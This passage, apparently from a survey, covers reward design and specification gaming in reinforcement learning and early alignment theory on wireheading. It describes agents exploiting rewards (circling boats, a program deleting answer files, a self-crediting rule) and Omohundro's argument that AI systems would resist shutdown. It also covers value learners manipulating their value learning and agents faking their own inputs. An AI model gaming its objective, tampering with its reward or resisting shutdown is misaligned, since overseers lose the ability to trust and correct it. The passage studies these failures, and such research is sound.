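The most obvious reward, a positive number for each meal and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues thought this was probably because the agent's estimates started near 0. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. With a reward of 0, it has no such reason to explore.

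Singh and colleagues report in one sentence that some of the lower-scoring reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agents did not eat often enough, although they were free of thirst for much more of their lives than agents with the best one.

Some rough arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the walk between water and food takes ten steps, a meal earns a reward of 1, and each step without thirst earns w. The agent sets out for the food after each drink and turns back as soon as it gets thirsty, sometimes before it arrives. A round trip then takes 17.5 steps on average, of which 10 are free of thirst, and the agent eats about 3.5 meals. Its average reward is therefore 0.20 + 0.57w per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns w per step and never eats. Staying is better if w is above about 0.46.

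The simulated agents seem to have been more sensitive than this, since penalties much larger than 0.04 lowered their fitness. They were still learning, and the benefit of water is much easier to discover than the benefit of leaving it. A designer who noticed that agents need water and added a generous bonus for it could easily have produced the same behaviour.

### Boxes and play

The paper's second experiment used the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half open for one step, during which the agent could eat. The box then opened fully and the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

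In one version of the experiment, food was available from the start and agents lived for 10,000 steps. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness. Under the best reward for this second version, a hungry agent received −0.05 for an ordinary step and −0.01 for a step on which a box was half open. This small difference was enough to make agents practise opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they began eating at a steady rate almost immediately, while agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

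A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues described the practice as play. They also reported a counterpart to the agents that drank too much. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than with the winning one, but did not take the time to eat.

The result supports the researchers' view that evolution could favour rewarding an animal for behaviour that is useless at the time. But their design choices helped play emerge. They had let the reward depend on the states of the boxes, and the search only decided how much each state was worth. They had also picked the probability of a box closing so that running back and forth between the boxes, as the best agents did, would beat waiting beside one.

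### Why the literal reward did worse than chance

The 2010 article also describes a smaller world, a 3×3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. The agent is a bird, and there is a worm at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

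This agent planned by counting what had followed each action, treating the frequencies as probabilities, and choosing the plan with the highest expected reward. It assumed that an action it had never tried would change nothing. It also planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it ignored that it had just found a corridor empty.

The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for novelty, each with its own weight. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c for an action that the bird had last taken in the same situation c steps earlier. The table gives averages over 200 runs.

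| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (fitness-based) | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the literal reward, the bird wanders until it finds its first worm. It has then learned that entering that square can lead to a worm, and it knows of no other source of food, so it keeps going back. After 99 empty visits, it still estimates the chance of a worm there at 1 in 100, which is better than the zero it expects everywhere else. But the new worm is in a different corridor and will stay there until the bird eats it, so the bird can keep returning to the empty square for the rest of its life. A bird that moves at random does better because it sometimes enters the other corridors.

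The best reward function gives the bird 0.89 for an action it has not taken for ten steps, about six times what it gives for eating a worm. This keeps the bird moving through the corridors, and the small reward for eating is enough to make it eat the worms it finds.

Sorg and colleagues repeated the test over 200,000 steps and added an agent that could keep track of which corridors it had checked. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird ate 0.075 per step with the best reward, about 65 percent as many, and fewer than two worms in the whole run with the literal reward.

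The literal reward correctly specified the designer's goal, which was for the bird to eat worms. The bird failed because its model of the world was wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a correct reward can work poorly for a limited learner, which is a different problem from specification risk.

The best reward does not always encourage novelty. In another world, Sorg and colleagues put a dark room between the agent and its food, and the agent could not tell the room's two squares apart. With the literal reward, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because it expected to sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalized it for going where its predictions were poor, whereas Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward had rewarded poor predictions. The agent then took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138.

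With its weights rounded off, this reward also worked in another world, where a giant fan blew the agent away from the food. The agent ate 0.080 worms per step there, compared with 0.034 under the literal reward. Sorg and colleagues also tried a standard test problem they had not built themselves, in which a two-jointed robot arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every setting except the crudest.

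### Planning further ahead

Sorg and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on an agent's limits by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. They returned to the three corridors but let the bird see the worm at all times. From the worst starting position, the bird had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. They built agents with planning depths from 0 to 9 and searched separately for the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty at each depth. They ran each agent 200 times for 200,000 steps.

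At depth 0 the agent moved at random, whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, so no other reward could improve on the literal one. At the depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

This fits the conjecture that a separate reward loses its advantage when an agent's limits disappear. It does not show that a reward designed for a weak agent is safe to use in a stronger one, because every depth had its own reward. Testing that would require giving the best reward for depth 3, for example, to the agent with depth 8. In the corridor of five squares, a change of that kind made a helpful bonus harmful. A bird that could see the worm but earned far more for novelty than for eating would probably waste a lot of time on detours. Sorg and colleagues could have run this test. They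 swapped rewards between the dark room and the windy world, but they reported no swap between weak and strong planners.

### Adjusting the reward during the agent's life

Exhaustive search takes thousands of simulated lifetimes. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, also from 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis presented policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which improves the reward during the agent's only lifetime.

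A planning agent turns its reward into behaviour by a known procedure, so the method can calculate how a small change in the reward would change the agent's choices. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as eating and novelty, and θ is the list of weights. Each step goes as follows.

1. The agent plans with its current reward, which gives every action a score. It then picks an action at random, with high-scoring actions more likely.
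2. It calculates how a small increase in each weight would have changed the probability of that action, and adds the result to a record, z, in which older entries gradually fade.
3. The designer's objective pays an amount r for the step, and the weights shift in the direction of z in proportion to r.

In symbols, where μ is the probability of the chosen action and ∇μ is the change in it for a small change in each weight:

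z ← βz + ∇μ/μ

θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

Here β sets how slowly the record fades, α is the learning rate, and λ can keep the weights from growing without limit. If the bird eats a worm just after several actions that a higher weight on novelty would have made more likely, the weight on novelty goes up. Sorg and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the weights settle, typically at a point where no small change would improve the designer's score, though a larger one might.

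They tested the method in the corridors, with the worm visible and one move in ten going astray. All the agents started with the literal reward. Agents that planned six steps ahead could already reach any worm in this version, and they gained nothing from adjusting their reward. Among agents that planned fewer steps ahead, those that adjusted their reward did better than those that kept it fixed.

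In another test, the researchers gave the agents a map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but all the agents eventually reached the best possible score, even those that kept planning with the false map. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper. If the reward can have a separate value for every action in every situation, then for any map, however wrong, some reward leads the agent to behave as well as it would with an accurate map.

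The numbers in such a reward partly correct for one agent's mistakes, so an agent with a better map might behave worse with the same numbers.

### Evolution, computing time and teams

Scott Niekum, then a student of Barto's, tried genetic programming, which improves computer programs by repeatedly varying and recombining the most successful ones. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the world of food and water, with each program serving as a reward function. When the programs received the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, the search found a better reward function than the best of the original 3,240, because it could use values between those on the researchers' list. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Niekum also gave some programs up to four random numbers unrelated to the task, which slowed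 the search only a little.

A later, longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), found such a search particularly useful when agents face a range of environments, when the environment changes, and when agents have short lives. The last two seem to matter most. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, noted that the improvement looked slight in an unchanging world and larger in the other cases.

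One objection to all these results is that the search takes computing time the agent could have used to plan further ahead. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) addressed this by counting the search as part of each agent's computing time. In a small foraging world, agents with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better if they spent some of that time improving their reward, while agents with more time did better if they spent it all on planning. In Othello, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision for the largest agent, but agents that did this still beat a fixed opponent more often than conventional agents given the same time. Sorg's table of six agents had left open whether a better reward helps more than better settings, and in these games it often did.

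Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, applied PGRD to pairs of agents. In one world, the pair had to gather food and repair a shelter, which broke down with a probability of 0.3 per step. Both agents worked for the same team score, but each adjusted its own weight on novelty. Typically, one agent learned a slightly positive weight and went looking for food, while the other learned a slightly negative weight and stayed at the shelter. Agents rewarded only with the team score divided the work less clearly, except at the greatest planning depth, where they divided it at least as well. In a second world, where the two had to corner their prey and had no separate jobs, a single learned reward for both worked better than two different ones.

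*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a more recent simulation that has no fitness function. Agents lose energy as they live and move, die of hunger or old age, and pass on their reward to their children with small random changes. The reward has only two numbers to set, one for eating and one for movement. The reward for eating became positive, as expected. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, which saves energy, and strongly positive in others. The positive movement rewards surprised the researchers because they can make agents overactive and inefficient at finding food.

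### Searching with a known score

The searches from 2009 to 2014 all shared Sorg's assumption that the objective is correct. Bratman and colleagues wrote that their approach "assumes that the human's objective reward function is known to begin with", and Liu and colleagues made the same assumption about the team's score. So the agents that drank too much were harmless, because the program counted their meals and rejected their reward. A designer who could measure only thirst would have ranked them above the winner. The experiments do not show how often designers make such mistakes or how much damage they do.

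Most of the simulated worlds were also tiny. The exception is Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions on a full-sized board, but its objective is the hardest to get wrong because everyone agrees on what counts as a win. These results therefore provide little evidence about tasks that are both large and hard to score, such as driving a car well.

People who design rewards by hand usually test far fewer than 3,240 rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues discussed such designers at the end of their 2010 article, where they quoted the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Their own best rewards broke this rule because they rewarded opening boxes and novelty. They still called it "good cautionary advice" for designers who rely on their own judgement, citing many examples of agents that learned to reach the rewarded subgoals but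 never achieved the task. They credited the success of their own rewards to extensive search.

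## Reported failures and the shaping theorem

People who write rewards by hand often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at a distant goal may take a very long time to reach it by chance. Two well-known failures of shaping appeared in ICML papers in 1998 and 1999, and the second paper also included a theorem about how to prevent them.

### A bicycle and a soccer robot

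Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, which required learning to balance and steer at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

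They explained that their reward function encouraged this circling. When the bicycle circles some distance from the goal, it heads roughly towards the goal for half of each lap. The agent was rewarded for that half and not penalized for the other, so every lap earned a net reward. This suggests penalizing the agent for driving away from the goal. By the end of the paper, they had an agent that could balance and drive to the goal.

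The soccer player in Murphy's survey who keeps touching the ball comes from a robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. They rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. It learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. Andre and Teller told Stuart Russell about this privately, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published the story in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They described some faults of this kind as "well-known 'bugs'", so specialists evidently already knew about them. They traced the bugs to bonuses of the wrong mathematical form and gave a rule for writing bonuses in the correct form.

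### Bonuses that cancel out

Call the task's own reward R, the base reward, and let F be the bonus for moving from state s to state s′. The designer trains the agent on R + F but cares about R. Ng and colleagues asked which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is, and sets

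F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal for R + F is then optimal for R, and vice versa.

To see why, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the bonuses, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second term, multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on along the path, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. (On an endless path, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. If the path ends, the final state needs a potential of 0.) Because −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

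In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gets the same result by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation. Klassen adds that the shift applies to every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonuses is nearly optimal without them. This matters in practice because learning rarely reaches the optimum.

The corridor of five squares can hold a small version of the bicycle problem. The bottom square is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. The designer adds 1 for each step down, towards the goal, and 0 for each step up. An agent in B can now step down to C and back up forever, which earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This loop is worth

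1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

The goal is worth only 1. Even with the bonuses on the way, going straight down from B returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than the loop returns, so the agent takes the loop.

The obvious fix is to give a penalty of 1 for each step up. A round trip then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted. Repeating the loop forever is still worth about 0.5, which is harmless here because going straight down is worth more. The γ in the formula for F removes this leftover reward.

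To follow the formula, let Φ be 1 in B, 2 in C and 0 in the other squares. Stepping from B to C earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so the agent now loses reward on every round trip.

| Plan, starting in B | Base reward only | With 1 for each step down | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down to the bottom | 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| Between B and C forever | 0 | 5.3 | −1 |
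| Up and out at the top | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each number in the last column is lower than the number in the first by 1, which is the potential of B. Consequently, the step into the bottom square carries a "bonus" of −2, which looks odd. The agent loses the potential it had in C, as it must whichever way it leaves the corridor.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from simple rescaling, can make the agent behave worse unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still safe, such as those of 0.01 and 0.02 for entering B and C in the earlier discussion of limited agents. But the designer could know that only by working through that particular corridor, whereas a potential-based bonus is safe in any environment. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*,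 later worked out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

All potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but some help the agent learn much more than others. Klassen points out in the slides that the ideal potential is the value function, which in the corridor is 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Every step down then has a total reward of 0 and every step up has a negative one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. But a designer who knew the value function would have nothing left for the agent to learn.

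Ng and colleagues therefore tested rough estimates. In one grid, the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step, and each move went as intended with probability 0.8. They set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward expected over the remaining steps, and also tried half that value. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. This second kind of potential is the safe way to do what Andre and Teller had tried, rewarding an agent for something useful along the way.

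### Which reward counts as the base

The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which policy is best under the base reward, even if that reward doesn't match what the designer wants. If the 0.5 for entering B is part of R and not a bonus added to it, looping endlessly between C and B remains the best policy whatever potential the designer uses.

A Lego robot showed the same problem in hardware. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases that researchers at DeepMind maintained, attributes the example to a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew on teaching reinforcement learning. According to the list, the robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. When it came to a curve, it learned to reverse along the straight section by alternating left and right turns. The task as written was to stay on the track, so no shaping potential would have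 helped. Someone had to notice that the task did not include making progress along the track.

On the five tests of anticipation, Randløv and Alstrøm noted that a reward can miss what its designer intended, reported a case and repaired it. Ng and colleagues added a formal account of the gap between the base reward and the shaped reward, along with a general remedy. But they took the base reward as given, much as Sorg took the designer's objective as given a decade later.

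Neither paper argued that the danger grows with capability, but the theorem is relevant to that claim. Unlike the bonuses that trapped the stronger planner in the corridor, a potential doesn't change which policy is best under the base reward, so a better maximiser can only come closer to that policy. This solves the problem of bonuses for agents of any strength, which patching after the fact cannot do. If the base reward is mistaken, the same guarantee means that a better maximiser comes closer to the best policy under the mistaken reward.

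The theorem also limits what an observer can infer about an agent's reward from its behaviour. An agent that behaves optimally for R also does so for R plus any potential-based bonus, so the observer cannot tell which reward it has. Skalse and colleagues treat this as part of a general ambiguity in reward learning, which combining different kinds of evidence can reduce. The difference may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment.

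### Why limited agents needed more than shaping

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, who worked on the optimal reward problem, knew the theorem well and thought it too restrictive for their purposes. Their 2010 article gave two main reasons, both from their own simulations.

The effect of a potential-based shaping reward wears off. Wiewiora had shown that, for an agent that learns values from experience, adding such a reward is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. In the world where boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have been useful only if its effect lasted 10,000 steps. Animal curiosity, which the researchers were trying to explain, does not fade in this way.

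The other, more basic reason is that keeping the best policy unchanged is of little use to an agent that cannot reach it. The clearest case is the bird whose wrong model of the world kept sending it back to an empty corridor. The cancellation in the proof also holds in a wrong model, so any potential based on what the bird could observe would have left its ranking of plans unchanged, and it would have kept visiting the corridor. The bird needed a reward that permanently changed that ranking, which the theorem rules out.

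Shaping can therefore make up for an agent's short-sightedness, as the value function did in the corridor, but not for a false model of its surroundings. The objection is right as far as it goes, but the theorem does not cover the rewards that helped the bird most. A designer who used them without a correct score to check them against would give up the theorem's guarantee with nothing to replace it.

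### The boat race and later collections

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives a first-hand account of an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

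This behaviour is very close to that of the bicycle agent, but the two reports treated it differently. Randløv and Alstrøm treated it as a practical problem to fix by adding a penalty. Clark and Amodei called their case harmless and amusing in itself, but argued that it is often infeasible to capture exactly what one wants from an agent, and that imperfect substitutes can lead to dangerous actions. They suggested three ways to rely less on a handwritten reward. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge its performance, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or it could learn from many similar games what players are usually supposed to do. They added that the last method might fail too, because an agent that had seen many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road could wrongly conclude that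 leaving it matters little where the stakes are higher.

Researchers in digital evolution, who breed programs or simulated creatures by selecting the highest scorers, had been having similar experiences since at least 1994. That year Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered this and 31 other anecdotes from the people involved. They thought the most common source of surprise was probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

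In some of these cases, the first patch failed. The researcher Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far from the ground the creature's lowest block got, and scores for some tall creatures improved nearly tenfold. These had a heavy head on a long thin pole and flipped over as they fell, lifting the foot of the pole into the air. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at a single point. His physicist collaborators corrected their model, but the search found another violation of physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

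Another case comes close to wireheading. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scored programs on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all the others, although they were still broken.

Lehman and colleagues admired much of this. They compared it to the work of lawyers who find loopholes, said it helps people debug their simulators, and hoped it would persuade biologists that digital organisms are worth studying. They did not present it mainly as a warning about advanced AI.

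Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, combined several existing lists and used the result to argue for safety research. Two years later the collection had about 60 entries. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They noted that an agent that finds a loophole is a success to someone testing a learning algorithm, because it did what was rewarded, but a failure to someone who wants the intended result. For example, an agent meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one flips the red block over instead to raise its bottom face.

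They then argued, as the papers of 1998 and 1999 had not, that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. A very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight mistake, where a poorer one would settle for something closer to what the designer meant. The corridor example supports this, at least in theory. The anecdotes are weak evidence for it, since hardly any of them compare a strong agent with a weak one on the same reward. Controlled studies that make this comparison came later.

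Krakovna and colleagues also described the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward, and warned that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. OpenAI's account describes the targets as the source of the game's own score, which was the agent's only reward. The shaping description is defensible, because the game's makers presumably placed the targets to lead players around the course. If the points are a badly designed bonus, a theorem from 1999 shows how to repair it. But if they are the base reward, potential-based shaping would leave circling as the best policy, and the remedy is to specify a different goal.

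### Selection, retelling and missing rates

Retellings have changed the bicycle experiment more than the boat race. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent rode around its starting point, in circles up to 100 metres across. In *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online post by Stuart Armstrong, the circles are "tiny" and near the start. In DeepMind's list, the agent circles the goal. The lesson is the same in each version, since a reward for approaching with no penalty for retreating could produce any of the three, but the differences suggest that people were copying from one another and not from the paper. Similarly, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the boat race as an event that happened after deployment, though it came from a training experiment.

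In a popular story, a neural network seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell the time of day. Gwern Branwen investigated the story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. The bicycle and boat cases are much better documented, because the people who trained those agents described the failures firsthand. The evidence for the soccer robot falls somewhere in between, because its makers told the story to a colleague.

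Even accurate anecdotes cannot show how common such failures are. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked a "greatest hits" collection. DeepMind's list took suggestions through an online form. Neither collected the runs where the reward worked as intended, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Failures could also be more common than the collections suggest. Lehman and colleagues said that most surprises of this kind go unpublished because researchers treat them as bugs and fix them.

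There is also some doubt about what belongs on such a list. Krakovna called the category "somewhat vague" in her post, and said it was for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. As late as April 2025, Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opened a talk with the boat race and remarked that you more or less know reward hacking when you see it. Counting cases would require a formal definition, and he went on to propose one.

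The question of anticipation, though, depends more on when these failures occurred than on how often. The bicycle experiment alone shows that by 1998 reinforcement learning researchers had seen an agent fail at its intended task by maximising the reward its designers had written. Lehman and colleagues warn that such outcomes look more predictable in hindsight than they did at the time, which is a reason not to fault Randløv and Alstrøm for failing to foresee this one.

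## Theory: what early alignment writers said about reward

Early alignment writers began with the case Sorg set aside, in which the designer's objective is wrong. They had few agents to experiment on, so they argued from thought experiments and, later, from mathematical models of ideal agents. Stuart Russell came to the same problem from academic machine learning, where he had begun his work on inferring rewards.

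### Rewarding a machine for smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines care about people. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build that recogniser into more capable machines as the source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had been doing.

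In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the machine to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about a goal that nobody had yet written down perfectly. In a simple design, whatever the programmers enter as the goal is the goal by definition, so the machine has no reason to accept a correction. Under Yudkowsky's approach, if a programmer later said "I got that wrong", that would be further evidence about the goal, so the machine would have a reason to accept the correction.

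Supporters of reinforcement were unconvinced. In *FAI and SSSM*, a mailing-list exchange from December 2002, their side brought up temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action earned a later reward. The other side, which recommended Yudkowsky's book, replied that this didn't seem relevant. Credit assignment helps a machine get more reward, but the dispute was about whether reward should be its goal.

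Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's plan in a chapter on AI and global risk, which he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. He used it as an example of technical failure, where code runs as written but does not do what its programmers expect. He argued that a network trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people might also count a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence rewarded by that network might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

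Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He wrote that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation. Hibbard also expected a superintelligent machine to recognise expressions better than any human, so molecular smiley faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that one can always appeal to a different algorithm that in some unspecified way doesn't have the problem.

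Yudkowsky later gave a better answer in *Magical Categories*. Any machine can distinguish a molecular smiley face from a human face because the pixels differ. But that doesn't determine which of them should count as a smile, and the training photographs can't either if none of them shows a molecular smiley face.

Hibbard was right that the argument did not depend on neural networks, but his own description of reinforcement learning supports Yudkowsky's worry. If motives and means are separate, improving the means does not correct the motives. A recogniser could pass every test on the scenes its makers can photograph, then fail once the agent can create new kinds of scene. The reward would stay the same throughout, as it did in the corridor of five squares, where a bonus trapped only the agent that planned further ahead.

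Yudkowsky's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. His main example of such a failure was the story of the neural network and the tanks. He admitted in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report of it, and Branwen later judged it a legend.

### The chess machine's counter

Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) argued that whatever goal an advanced AI system has, it will usually achieve it better by improving itself, keeping the goal unchanged, protecting itself and acquiring resources. He wrote that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless it was carefully designed, because it can't win games while it is off.

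He did not think that such a system would normally wirehead. Suppose the chess machine's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it counts its wins in memory. It could increase the counter without playing. But if its model of the world represents chess and winning correctly, it can predict that doing this would lead it to win fewer games. That outcome is worse by the machine's own goal, so it will try to protect the counter from tampering.

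Omohundro's argument depends on the machine's goal being about games. A reinforcement learner's goal is to maximize the total reward it receives, so raising the counter is itself the goal. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey completed in 2013, Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, although many people thought such machines would choose not to wirehead.

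Omohundro also reported a real case second-hand. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from around 1980, rated its own rules by how much they contributed to good results. One rule looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It soon had a very high rating despite contributing nothing.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) stated the argument about reinforcement learning mathematically. Dewey started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect reinforcement learner, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

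Let a be the agent's next action, h a complete history that might follow, and R(h) the total reward in that history. A reward maximiser picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) R(h), summed over all histories h

A history can have a high R(h) because people rewarded the agent for good work, or because the agent took control of the reward. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so Dewey concluded that very intelligent reward maximisers would often work against us.

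The designers could replace R(h) with a utility function U(h), which scores the history itself. Dewey pointed out that this form guarantees nothing, because one can describe any agent as maximising some such function. Sorg made a similar point about rewards that year, using his reward that amounts to a set of orders. The designers would also have to write U correctly before switching the agent on.

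Dewey's own proposal was the value learner, which is uncertain about U. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how likely each one is to be right given everything in h. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h), summed over histories h and utility functions U

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this kind of agent with a drone that can bring a sandwich to your office or your home. Suppose the drone estimates a 0.6 chance that you want the sandwich at the office and a 0.4 chance that you want it at home. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 at the office but only 0.5 at home, because the sandwich will be cold by then. Delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing. Flying straight to the office therefore has an expected value of 0.6, and flying straight home has 0.2. If the drone can ask you first without reducing the value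 of either delivery, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. This gives the drone a reason to find out what you want, which a reward maximiser has only if asking increases its reward.

The same formula can also give it a reason to cheat, because the drone judges each future by the utility functions that will seem likely in that future. Suppose the drone can ask a leading question to which you would always answer "the office", and its rule takes your answers at face value. Asking that question is worth 1 under the formula, so the drone asks it and delivers to the office, which is the wrong place 40 percent of the time. A better rule would treat the answer to a leading question as no evidence, but then the designers have to get the rule right instead of the utility function.

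Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out when some value-learning agents have an incentive to manipulate the process by which they learn their values, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) extended the analysis, showing that an agent that can rig its learning process may follow a policy that is certain to do worse than another available policy by every reward function it is considering.

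Some readers objected to Dewey's paper before it was published. In a Usenet discussion that Tim Tyler (2011) began under the title *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch complained that the paper was about reinforcement learning machines but never mentioned reinforcement learning or work in the field. The published abstract does mention reinforcement learning. Welch agreed that very intelligent reward maximisers would wirehead, but thought that value learners would too, because some hardware has to calculate the expected value, and the agent can tamper with that hardware whether or not the designer counts it as part of the agent.

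Tyler partly agreed, but argued that a designer who makes the critic part of the agent can build in the goal, whereas an agent with an outside critic has to work the goal out from the rewards. Both have a point, because access to the hardware makes tampering possible, but an agent that judges the consequences of tampering by its present goal, like Omohundro's chess machine, may have no reason to do it.

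### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which ideal agents would tamper with their own inputs. Ring worked at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano, and Orseau was in Paris. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

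They compared four agents, each as intelligent as AIXI but with a different aim.

- **The reinforcement learner** wants reward, and the reward is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- **The goal-seeker** wants to reach a particular goal, and it judges whether it has done so from its observations. It programs the box to show it whatever it would see on success.
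- **The prediction-seeker** wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce an easy sequence and stops looking at the world.
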